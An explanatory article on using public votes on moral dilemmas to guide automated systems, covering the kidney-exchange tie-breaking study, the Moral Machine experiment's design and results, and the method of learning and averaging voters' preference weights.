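# Public voting on moral scenarios as a guide to automated decisions

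## What is scenario voting, and why put moral trade-offs to the public?

Scenario voting uses public opinion to guide automated systems that must choose between outcomes that are each bad for someone. Researchers describe concrete cases to many people, ask which outcome they prefer, and use the answers to inform, or sometimes determine, what the system does. The method developed in the late 2010s, mostly in work on self-driving cars and organ allocation. It draws on moral psychology and on computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists brake failure in a driverless car, priorities in kidney exchange and assistance to judges among the possible applications.

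### One kidney, two patients

Suppose one donor kidney is available and two patients could take it. The first is 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month before the diagnosis, and has no other major health problems. The second is 30, had five drinks a day, and has skin cancer in remission. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put this choice and 27 variations on it to 289 people.

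The researchers wanted the answers for a kidney exchange, a scheme in which patients swap donors when their own are willing but incompatible. Software plans the trades because there are too many possible combinations for a human planner. In the baseline version, it looks for the plan with the most transplants, and sometimes two plans tie. Who gets a kidney and who does not then depends on the inner details of the program.

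The project had four stages, and most scenario voting follows a similar path. The first stage is writing the scenarios. A *scenario* describes a case in which a system must choose between two or more outcomes. Each outcome a voter can pick is an *alternative*. Here, the alternatives are giving the kidney to the older patient and giving it to the younger one. Alternatives differ in their *features*, which are recorded properties such as age or drinking.

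To avoid picking the features themselves, Freedman and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked each person to name four things about a patient that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four it ought not to. Participants named age 80 times as something to consider, health behaviour such as diet or drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. Having dependents came fourth, at 18. The researchers admit that age probably scored higher because the instructions had given it as an example. The top three became the features, each with two possible values, which made eight possible patients. The vote left out everything else about a patient, such as children at home or a criminal record.

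A new group of 289 people then voted. Each person saw all 28 possible pairs of the eight patients and picked one patient from each pair. Each choice is called a *pairwise comparison*, and the study collected 8,092 of them.

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure for combining the votes. One such rule could be to count the votes on each pair. Freedman and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model that gives each type of patient a single score, with a higher score meaning that a randomly chosen respondent is more likely to favour that patient. The overall favourite, a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, scored 1. The 70-year-old in the case above scored 0.070 and the 30-year-old 0.036, so light drinking and good health together outweighed a forty-year age difference.

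In the last stage, the researchers fed the scores into the matching software, in simulation only, and used them just to break ties. The software first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the plan of that size whose patients have the highest total score. In a tie between the two patients above, the 70-year-old gets the kidney. A high score can never outweigh an extra transplant, because the researchers had not asked respondents to compare two patients of one kind with three of another.

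### Surveys, votes and deliberation

A polling company could have carried out the first three stages unchanged as an opinion survey, which is complete once someone has reported what people think. The exercise is a vote, in the sense used here, when the organisers intend to use the answers to guide or bind a system.

Votes collected to study moral judgment can also be used to automate decisions. The Moral Machine, a website that collected millions of choices about crashes of self-driving cars, began as research into how people make such judgments. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used that data to build a procedure for automating the choice, without asking people any new questions.

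Deliberation is structured discussion, with information and reasons, before or alongside a vote. A group deliberating about who should receive a kidney can ask a doctor how serious skin cancer in remission is, hear someone defend the older patient, and change its mind. The 289 respondents had a short description of how waiting lists work and could not ask anyone questions. They took seven minutes on average, or at most about 15 seconds per comparison. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and want whoever makes these judgments for a real kidney exchange to have access to expert advice on matters such as the cancer prognosis.

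### Where the format comes from

The two-outcome scenario comes from the trolley problem. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track where five men are working onto a track where one is. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the puzzle. In the best-known variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. The choice is still between one life and five, yet most people who would divert the trolley refuse to push the man. Philosophers used such contrasts to test moral principles against intuitions. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) explains that psychologists later used the cases to study how people actually decide.

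Scenario voting keeps the same structure of two bad outcomes, no third option, and details that a researcher can change one at a time. In the version for cars, the brakes fail while five pedestrians are crossing ahead, and the car can avoid them only by swerving into a barrier, which would kill its only passenger. The researcher can then put three passengers in the car, or make two of them children. Since everything else stays fixed, a shift in the answers suggests that the changed detail made the difference. The scenarios achieve this clarity by leaving out features of real crashes, which offer more than two options and have uncertain outcomes.

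### Reasons for asking the public

Published codes of AI ethics list many values but give little guidance on what to do when two of them conflict. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion to guide public policy* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot caregiver whose patient refuses to take a medicine. Respecting the patient's autonomy would mean accepting the refusal, but protecting the patient's health would mean calling the doctor. A code that lists both values doesn't help the robot choose. Moral theory might rank them, but ethicists hold many different theories, and Freedman and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify building only one of them into a machine.

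Committees also struggle to settle moral trade-offs. In 2016 Germany set up an expert commission to write ethical rules for automated vehicles. The commission's ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but its next sentence allows that programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Awad, Anderson and colleagues find this understandable, because committing to one side of a trade-off is a heavy responsibility for a few people when every side is defensible. Noothigattu and colleagues go further and argue that if ethicists cannot agree on principles, designers can do without shared principles and combine people's opinions on particular dilemmas.

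Freedman and colleagues give several reasons why computers end up making moral choices. A crash leaves no time to call a human. Choosing which advertisement to show is too trivial to bother a human with, although millions of such choices may matter a good deal together. In kidney exchange, the moral question is tied to a computation that no human can do. The system has to act even if no one sets a policy, and in kidney exchange the choice then depends on incidental details of how the program was written.

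The same is true of ordinary driving. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist shifts risk from one to the other, or to its own passengers, whenever it gives one of them more room. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues imagine two driving programs that would each cut deaths from 100 to 20. One would kill 15 passengers and five cyclists, and the other would kill one passenger and 19 cyclists. A company that releases either program has chosen how to divide those deaths between passengers and cyclists, even if nobody there considered the question.

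Noothigattu and colleagues propose the public's vote as a fallback, used only when every technical means of escape and every legal constraint has failed to settle the matter. Designers can add agreed principles later and still have a way to decide the remaining cases. This shows that such cases need some method of decision, but not that the method should be a vote, since a lottery would also decide them.

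A more direct reason is that people have to live with the results, which supports two separate arguments. The first is that they are entitled to a say. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) describes a proposal for "algorithmic social contracts", under which the people affected by a system could hold its developers to account and could vote and negotiate on trade-offs, such as a feature that makes pedestrians safer and passengers less safe. The second is that people may not use a system whose choices they dislike. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) warn that even a solution all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens disliked it and avoided driverless cars. This second argument rests on a prediction about consumers, so it fails if buyers turn out not to care, but the first would hold even if everyone bought the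 cars without complaint.

Finally, policymakers need to know where the public will resist their rules. The German commission prohibits any distinction between victims by age, while visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues say that regulators who refuse children a special status must be ready to explain why and must expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, though they do not say that regulators should give way. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem* extends the point to people who think the public is wrong, since anyone who hopes to argue citizens out of their preferences first has to find out what those preferences are.

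### The case for leaving it to experts and elected bodies

The opposing view, that experts should make such decisions, goes back to Plato. The American philosopher John Dewey replied, in effect, that the public can contribute well if someone explains the issues clearly. The modern argument for experts relies on representative government. Elected politicians appoint regulators, who have the time to work through the facts and whose job is to weigh the options. Someone clicking through dilemmas on a website has done none of that work and may bring racist or sexist attitudes to the task. A majority can also vote repeatedly for its own interests at the expense of the same minority.

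Much of this summary draws on advocates of scenario voting, who set out the objections themselves and concede a good deal. Members of the Moral Machine team write in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that ethical trade-offs should be regulated by policy experts rather than by referendum. In the Behavioral Scientist article *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, they add that the preferences people report do not necessarily make wise or just policy.

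Their defence, in Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, is narrower. Even a wise and well-meaning expert needs some way to learn what the public's interest is, and the usual methods work poorly. Telephone polls reach only people who pick up, and polls in general rarely uncover the reasons behind an answer. Public comment periods on draft regulations attract people who already follow the subject and can read the technical language. An online game is cheap and enjoyable by comparison, and it lets researchers run controlled experiments on what influences people's judgments. However, it is not obviously more representative. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and the team warns policymakers against treating their answers as the final word on what the public wants.

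So neither camp has much reason to object to asking people. The dispute is over how much power to give the answers.

### Three uses of a vote

A vote can simply describe what respondents prefer, but this does not by itself determine what an automated system should do. The description is enough for a regulator who wants to anticipate a backlash. As with any survey, its accuracy depends on whether the sample resembles the population and whether respondents understood the question.

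A vote can also serve as advice to someone with the authority to decide, who may set it aside. The Moral Machine team recommends this use, and suggests that a commission unable to settle a question like the one in Germany's ninth rule could treat citizens' preferences as a tiebreaker. An adviser's reasons matter as well as the verdict, but a vote count reveals little about voters' reasons. An official who sees only that people would spare the young cannot tell whether this reflects a considered view about years of life lost or a dislike of the old.

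The vote can also be the decision itself. The organisers fix an aggregation rule in advance, and its result determines what the system does, with no official in between. Noothigattu and colleagues had to design their procedure this way because nobody can review a choice that a car makes in a fraction of a second. The tie-breaking scores for kidneys would work the same way over a much narrower range of decisions, although Freedman and colleagues do not advocate using their numbers in a real exchange, and say that patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers would first need a part in setting them. When the vote is the decision, any flaw in the exercise, such as a feature missing from the scenarios or a group missing from the sample, directly affects the outcome. This use also assumes, as the other two need not, that a majority's preference has some authority over the people who bear the harm.

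One of these uses can easily turn into another unannounced. When an official follows the public's advice every time, the advice becomes the decision. The same happens when a developer programs published survey results into a product, and the people who answered the survey may never hear of it.

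## What did the Moral Machine ask, and what did people choose?

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016, first in English and later in nine more languages. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people from 233 countries, dependencies and territories had used it to make 39.61 million decisions about car crashes. Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018.

### Thirteen crashes

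A visitor to the site saw two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had just failed. One showed what would happen if the car stayed on course and the other what would happen if it swerved, with skulls marking the characters who would die. The visitor read the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicked on one of the pictures. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Anyone unsure what the icons meant could press a button for a written description.

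Each session consisted of thirteen such crashes, and visitors could play as many sessions as they liked or leave halfway through. At the end, the site showed them which character they had spared most, which they had sacrificed most, and how their priorities compared with other people's. It also offered an optional survey about their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion.

The scenarios used 20 characters: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

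Awad and colleagues used these characters to test nine trade-offs. Six concern who is at risk: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, younger or older, fit or large, female or male, and higher or lower social status. Each session had two scenarios on each of those six, plus one in which the software picked both groups entirely at random. The other three concern the situation: whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The software varied these three across all the scenarios.

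The two sides usually had the same number of characters, from one to five, so that a scenario about age would not also be about numbers. To test the effect of numbers, the software put identical groups on both sides and added one to four characters to one of them. The nine trade-offs allow about 26 million scenarios, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

The Moral Machine researchers chose the nine factors themselves, whereas Freedman and colleagues had asked members of the public which features of a kidney patient should count. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that the researchers did not ask visitors whether they would rather save people of their own ethnic group, nationality or religion. They think many people would have said yes, since smaller trolley studies have found such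 preferences.

### Isolating the effect of one feature

The site's scenarios varied several features at once, so it is hard to tell from a single answer why the visitor gave it. Someone who spares a girl crossing legally rather than an old man crossing illegally may care about age, sex or the law. The researchers separated these influences with conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies the features at random and estimates the effect of each one from a large number of choices.

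"The Moral Machine experiment" measures preferences with the *average marginal component effect*. This is the probability that respondents spare a group with a given feature, minus the probability that they spare a group with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else that varied. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the feature made no difference on average.

In an example with invented numbers, respondents judge 100 scenarios, each with a group of children on one side and a group of elderly people on the other. They spare the children in 75 scenarios and the elderly people in 25. The effect of being young is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

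Now suppose that some respondents also dislike making the car swerve. In 50 of the scenarios the car is heading for the children, and respondents spare the children in 36 of them. In the other 50 it is heading for the elderly people, and respondents spare the children in 39. Reluctance to swerve means the children are spared less often in the first half and more often in the second. Because the software decides at random which group is in the car's path, these changes roughly cancel out, and the effect of age is still 0.50.

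The same 100 answers also show how strongly respondents preferred not to swerve. They kept the car on course in 14 scenarios in the first half and 39 in the second, for a total of 53, and swerved in the other 47. The effect of staying on course is therefore 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06. If the software had always pointed the car at the elderly people, staying on course would always have saved the children, and nobody could have distinguished a preference for saving children from a preference for not swerving.

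The real calculation needed some adjustments. Passengers cannot jaywalk, for example, so Awad and colleagues compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenarios without a crossing signal. Scenarios without signals also came up more often, so the researchers gave them less weight.

When every scenario sets one side of a trade-off against the other, an effect of 0.50 means that the favoured side wins three quarters of the votes, not half. The effect does not show how those votes divide among people. It would be 0.50 if three quarters of respondents always saved the children and the rest always saved the elderly, but also if every respondent saved the children three times in four.

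The size of an effect also depends on which groups the researchers pair. Late in the project they added scenarios that set similar groups against each other, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. If they had included these scenarios and given them equal weight, the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species would each have halved, because a preference for women, for example, cannot affect a choice between two groups of men.

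### What people chose

All nine worldwide preferences were clear enough, given the number of decisions, that chance is not a plausible explanation. Awad and colleagues report effects of 0.49 for age and 0.06 for staying on course, and show the others on a chart. The table lists the trade-offs from the strongest worldwide preference to the weakest. Its last column gives the approximate range of effects across countries, read from the axes of the paper's plots.

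| Trade-off | Side that respondents favoured | Effect across countries (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | Humans | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| More or fewer characters | More | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Younger or older | Younger | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Crossing legally or illegally | Legally | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Higher or lower social status | Higher | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Fit or large | Fit | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Female or male | Female | 0 to 0.3 |
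| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians | 0 to 0.2 |
| Staying on course or swerving | Staying | 0 to 0.09 |

An effect of 0.49 for age means that the younger group won about 74% of the time. That group did not always include children, since some scenarios set adults against elderly people. The effect of 0.06 for staying on course means that this option won about 53% of the time, so visitors were close to indifferent about whether the car had to swerve. This is a little surprising, given how much of the trolley literature is about the difference between acting and letting something happen.

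Awad and colleagues emphasise the top three results. The next few are harder to defend. To test social status, the experiment compared homeless people with executives, and respondents favoured the executives. An effect of 0.2, at the low end of the national range, means respondents spared the executives 60% of the time, and an effect of 0.5 means 75%. Respondents also favoured athletes over large people and women over men, though less strongly.

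A separate analysis used the fully random scenarios to compare single characters with an ordinary adult man or woman. Respondents were most likely to spare the baby, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. The probability of sparing a lone girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing a lone adult, and the probability of sparing a lone cat was 0.16 lower. The elderly man and woman ranked below the homeless person, and the criminal ranked below the dog. These gaps look small next to the main effects, probably because the other side of the road could hold up to five characters of any kind, so changing one character often could not change the outcome.

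In the supplement, Awad and colleagues explain that the site's categories reflect how people commonly perceive the characters, and add, "we do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others".

### Differences between respondents and between countries

Nearly half a million people filled in enough of the survey for the researchers to compare groups of respondents. Men had a weaker preference for sparing women than women did, and more religious respondents had a stronger preference for humans over pets and a weaker one for people crossing legally. These differences were all small, and none of the six characteristics in the survey reversed a preference. Even the oldest quarter of respondents preferred to spare the young, though they may not have been very old, since most of the sample were in their twenties and thirties. The survey always came after the dilemmas, so making those 13 choices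 could have affected what people reported about their politics or religion.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and calculated the nine effects for each. A clustering algorithm, which repeatedly merges the most similar countries or groups of countries, then sorted them into three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, with the Scandinavian countries close together inside it and the Commonwealth countries forming another subgroup.
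- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young, and its preference for people of higher status, were weaker than elsewhere.
- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America together with France and some territories with French influence. It favoured the young, women, the fit and people of higher status more strongly than the other clusters did, and humans over pets less strongly.

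The preference for pedestrians over passengers and the preference for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three.

The clusters of countries loosely match an established map of world cultures based on surveys of values. When the researchers divided the countries into nine clusters to compare with the map's nine cultural groups, about 59% of countries were in a cluster where their own cultural group was the most common, a much higher share than random assignment produced.

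It is easy to read too much into comparisons between clusters, because the published chart uses standardised scores. These show whether a cluster is above or below the average country on one trade-off, but not whether people in that cluster care more about one trade-off than another. Savulescu and colleagues write that Eastern countries had a weaker preference for the young than for the law-abiding, but establishing that would require the unstandardised effects.

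The project's public website has a similar problem. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), the site rescales each preference across 117 countries, from 0 for the country where it is weakest to 1 for the country where it is strongest. People in a country that scores 0 for sparing the young still spared the younger group about 70% of the time, judging by the low end of the range in the table, though the score can make them look indifferent to age.

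Awad and colleagues then checked whether national preferences go together with other facts about a country. They used rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The more a country differs culturally from the United States, the more its choices on the site differed from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. They report six more links, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.5:

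- People in individualistic cultures had stronger preferences for sparing more characters and for sparing the young. The researchers connect the second result to the respect that collectivist cultures give to older people.
- People in richer countries, and in countries with a stronger rule of law, were harder on jaywalkers. Where fewer people follow rules and punishment is weaker, respondents may see less wrong in crossing on red.
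- People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured executives over homeless people more strongly.
- People in countries where women have better health and survival prospects, relative to men, favoured female characters more strongly.

These links are moderate, and the researchers do not claim to know what causes them. They speculate that living with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that a society's attitude to equality may influence both how much inequality it tolerates and how its members play the game.

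### Who took part

The Moral Machine took answers from anyone who visited its website rather than drawing a sample. Among the visitors who answered the survey, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The worldwide figures also depend on where visitors lived, and the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France contributed more than most countries. Awad and colleagues considered giving every country equal weight, but Luxembourg would then count as much as India. Weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. They regard each of these options as defensible and open to criticism, and left the figures unweighted.

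The researchers tested how the results might have differed with a more representative American sample. They divided the American respondents who took the survey into 300 groups by age, sex, income and education, and compared each group's share with its share in US census data. They gave more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups and less to those from overrepresented ones. Twenty of the groups had no respondents, but these made up less than 4% of the population. The effects hardly changed, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

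This is only partly reassuring. Re-weighting corrects for a shortage of older women only if the older women who play a game about car crashes choose as other older women would. The researchers call this a strong assumption, and they ran the check for only one of their 130 countries. The correlations with culture and institutions are a little more reassuring, since random clicking could not have produced them. But they would look much the same if visitors in every country differed from their compatriots in the same way, for instance by being mostly young men who like technology.

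The preferences also kept their direction whether a scenario came early or late in the session, whether an outcome appeared on the left or the right, and whether people used a phone or a computer. They held in an analysis of only each person's first complete session, before the site had shown them a summary of their choices. People who opened the written description had stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures. This suggests that some visitors misread the icons and that the published effects are slightly too small.

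### Later studies

Researchers have more control when they recruit respondents instead of waiting for visitors. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) used the site's design tool to create dilemmas for an experiment with 2,086 paid online participants. Five of the 28 dilemmas each person saw were attention checks, in which the car could either save everyone or kill everyone, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose to kill everyone more than once. Awad and colleagues' main analysis of the website's data excluded only responses that took longer than 30 minutes. Careless clicking would have pulled the measured effects towards zero, so it cannot explain the strong preferences, but people who answered as a joke could have distorted the results in either direction.

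Representative samples are possible on a smaller scale, though Awad and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to test all nine trade-offs on such samples in hundreds of countries. In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden, who made 12,815 decisions. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies designed to replicate the Moral Machine, with more than 12,000 decisions by people in the United States and Denmark. All three countries belong to the Western cluster, so these studies cannot confirm or refute the differences between clusters.

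Experiments using a different method also found a preference for saving more lives. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people judged a crash from the perspective of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. In all three roles, they became more willing to sacrifice the passenger as the number of pedestrians at risk grew.

The choice between passengers and pedestrians was much less stable. People who took the pedestrian's point of view were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people who took the passenger's were the least willing. This gap persisted even when many pedestrians were at risk. The preference for pedestrians was also the only one that shifted when Awad and colleagues re-weighted their American data, so the website's slight majority for pedestrians is weak evidence of what people want.

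Bigman and Gray (2020) dispute the preferences about personal features. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they argue that people seemed to want the young and old, or rich and poor, treated unequally because they were forced to choose between them. If they are right, giving a representative sample the same forced choices would reproduce the result without making it more informative.

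### What the authors wanted the data used for

Awad and colleagues present the three strongest preferences, for sparing humans, more lives and the young, as "building blocks" for discussing machine ethics, and accept that policymakers may reject them. They think manufacturers and regulators should at least know what people prefer in the countries where they work, partly to predict whether driverless cars will sell. The skewed sample may even help with that prediction, since it probably resembles the first buyers.

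The Moral Machine team also lists what the scenarios left out. Every character was certain to live or die, and the car always had correct information about whether it faced a child or an adult. No real car has such information. The characters were also never related to the respondent, although the team's earlier work had found that this made little difference. A car that followed these preferences would often be acting on a guess about someone's age, and the website had no question about whether people would still want the car to follow them in that case.

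Awad and colleagues make their most restrictive statement in a footnote to the supplement, where they write that they do not suggest that self-driving cars should discriminate by any of the site's classifications. This is hard to reconcile with the article itself, where they recommend the preference for the young as a building block, although age is one of those classifications. In the closing paragraphs, they also write of the chance to make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". A reader could cite the same publication to support either treating the votes as background information or programming them into cars.

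Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, who co-wrote the article, had already worked with Noothigattu and colleagues on the 2017 procedure for automating the choice, which used 18,254,285 of the site's comparisons by 1,303,778 voters. *How does the method change what we measure?*, a comparison of text surveys with virtual reality, says that studies of this kind are not meant as a blueprint for cars, although they can supply starting values for formal models of decisions.

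## How do votes become a rule that a machine can apply?

A car that relied on stored answers from the Moral Machine would keep encountering cases that almost nobody had voted on. Its designers therefore need to predict how people would vote on a new case and then resolve the disagreements among them. Noothigattu and colleagues do both by collecting pairwise comparisons, learning each voter's preference weights, averaging the weights over all voters, and picking the alternative that scores highest with the averaged weights.

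### Learning one voter's weights

Noothigattu and colleagues recommend collecting a few dozen comparisons per voter. For the Moral Machine data, they turned each alternative into a list of 23 numbers. Twenty of these count the characters of each type, such as girls or male doctors, and another gives the total. The remaining two record whether the group is inside the car and whether it is crossing legally. The list has no entry for whether the car must swerve.

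The next step is to find the voter's *preference weights*, one number per feature, which summarise how much each feature counts in that person's choices. Noothigattu and colleagues used a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. Each alternative has an average value for the voter, which is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Whenever the voter looks at an alternative, its apparent value differs from the average by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The voter picks whichever alternative looks better at that moment. Under these assumptions, the probability that the voter chooses alternative X over alternative Z is:

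P(X over Z) = Φ(β·(X − Z))

X and Z are the two lists of features, so X − Z is the list of differences between them. β (beta) is the voter's list of preference weights. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results, which gives a single score. Φ (phi) is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which converts the score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 1 gives 84% and a score of −1 gives 16%.

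The weights can't be observed directly, so the software searches for the ones that would have made the voter's answers most probable. This is called maximum likelihood estimation. Because the model only adds terms together, the search can't settle on weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall, and a computer can repeat it for more than a million people.

The weights describe people's choices and do not measure moral value. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, it does not follow that treating the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. A similar caution applies to the weights in Noothigattu and colleagues' own model. It assumes the same amount of randomness in everyone, so a person who always sides with the law-abiding group gets a large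 weight on legality, and a person who wavers gets a small one. A weight's size reflects how reliably the feature predicts the person's answers. Treating it as strength of feeling is an extra assumption, though a fairly natural one.

### Averaging the weights

Suppose there are just two features, the number of lives saved and whether the car obeys the traffic rules. Alternative X saves one more life than Z but breaks a rule, so X − Z is (1, −1). Three people vote:

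| | Weight on lives | Weight on rules | Score of X − Z | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 58% |
| Voter 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 58% |
| Voter 3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 4% |
| Average of the weights | 0.73 | 1.2 | −0.47 | 32% |

Two of the three voters lean towards X, so X would win a head count by 2 to 1. With the averaged weights, X scores 0.47 below Z, so the car chooses Z. Averaging counts the strength of a preference as well as the number of people who hold it, and the two voters who favour X are close to indifferent, while the third strongly opposes it. Any score below −0.4 from the third voter would have outweighed the other two.

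Some people will see this as an improvement on a head count, because one person who cares a great deal can prevail over two who barely mind. But it also gives some voters more influence than others, and it gives voters a reason to exaggerate.

Noothigattu and colleagues average the voters' models in advance because a car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million of them. They wanted to replace those models with a single one that reproduces the full mix of voters' opinions, but found no straightforward way to compute it. Instead, they chose the model whose values for each alternative are as close as possible to the average of the voters' values, and proved that averaging the weights of the voters' models produces it.

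### Why the choice of voting rule stops mattering

With more than two alternatives, reasonable voting rules can produce different winners. Suppose a car can go left, straight on or right, and five voters rank these options. Three rank left first, straight second and right third. The other two rank straight first, right second and left third. If only first places count, left wins by 3 to 2.

The *Borda count* uses the whole ranking, giving each alternative points according to its place. With three alternatives, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Left gets 6 points, straight gets 7 and right gets 2, so straight wins. Suppose a parked lorry then blocks the way to the right. The voters' preferences between left and straight haven't changed, but left now wins by 3 points to 2. A car that used this rule could therefore choose between left and straight differently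 depending on whether it could also turn right, even though it wouldn't turn right in either case.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that these difficulties disappear once a single model of the kind described above represents society. The alternative with the highest average value then wins, or at least ties for first place, under every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all alternatives alike, and never harms an alternative when voters move it up their rankings. The Borda count, counting first places and most other familiar rules meet these conditions. The car therefore doesn't need to run an election and can instead multiply each alternative's features by the averaged weights, add up the results and choose the alternative with the highest total. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that removing a losing alternative cannot change the Borda result under such a model.

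Suppose left has a higher average value than straight. The model adds the same kind of random error to both, so any ranking with left above straight is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. These probabilities stand for shares of the electorate, so at least as many voters hold the first ranking as the second. There is therefore no reason for a rule that treats the alternatives alike to elect straight and reject left.

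The five voters above do not fit this pattern. Three of them rank left, straight, right, and nobody ranks straight, left, right, which gives left the advantage over straight. But two of them rank straight, right, left, and nobody ranks left, right, straight, which gives straight the advantage. No single model of this kind could have produced these voters, because it would give the same alternative the advantage in both comparisons. Real populations may well look like this when they contain groups with different priorities. Averaging the weights replaces such a population with one imaginary voter who is slightly unsure of everything, and the theorem applies only to that voter. It shows that the choice of rule makes no difference once averaging has removed most of the disagreement, but not that the rules would give the same result for the real voters.

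Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a few models might represent a population more accurately than one. The theorem would then no longer apply, and someone would have to work out how to combine the models and whether a car could do so fast enough.

### What the tests measured

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted weights for all 1.3 million voters, averaged them, and tested the result on 3,000 cases. The averaged model picked the same winner as their benchmark in 98.2% of cases with two alternatives and 95.1% of cases with ten.

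The benchmark for these figures was a Borda count of rankings that the software generated by repeatedly drawing a voter at random and applying that voter's fitted model. No one voted on the test cases themselves. The 98.2% shows that replacing 1.3 million separate models with one averaged model changes little, but it doesn't measure how accurately those models represent their voters.

Even as a check on averaging, the test can miss cases where the result goes against the majority. In the example with three voters, two lean towards X, but so slightly that the fitted models would vote for X only 40% of the time on average. The benchmark would therefore choose Z, as averaging does, and the test would record an agreement. The two procedures can differ when a few voters have extreme weights, because the benchmark limits each voter to one vote while averaging puts no limit on a weight. If the first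 two voters had scored X at 0.8 and the third at −3, the average would still favour Z, at −0.47, but X would win the benchmark with about 53% of the votes.

Checking the fitted weights requires knowing the true ones, so Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters. They gave each voter random weights on ten features, generated comparisons from those weights, and tried to recover the weights from the comparisons. The recovered weights produced the correct collective winner among five alternatives 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% of the time with 100.

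The real voters made about 14 comparisons each, between scenarios described by 23 features. In the simulation, accuracy with 30 comparisons fell to 74.6% when the number of features rose from ten to 20. Fourteen answers cannot determine 23 weights, and many different sets of weights will usually predict all of a person's answers correctly. Multiplying every weight in such a set by ten improves the statistical fit further, so with this little data the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much the voter cares about that feature.

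Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons may be too few and that visitors may have answered carelessly, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out across so many people. Their simulations offer some support, since doubling the number of voters to 40, with 30 comparisons each, raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%. However, averaging over more visitors will not remove a mistake that many of them share, such as misreading the same icon. The simulated voters also followed the model exactly, so the simulations could not test whether real people choose by adding up weights.

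### Sharing information between voters

One way to make up for the shortage of answers from each person is to use other people's answers. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, assume that the members of a group, such as a country, have weights scattered around a shared average. The model estimates the average, the spread and each person's weights together. For someone who has answered only a few questions, it estimates weights close to the group average. Those estimates move away from the average if further answers justify it.

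The model also estimates which weights are correlated. If people in a group who favour babies also tend to favour pregnant women, the software can use one answer about a baby to help estimate both weights. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of weights to learn by breaking characters down into broader features. A female doctor, for example, counts as female and as a doctor, so an answer about her also bears on choices about other women.

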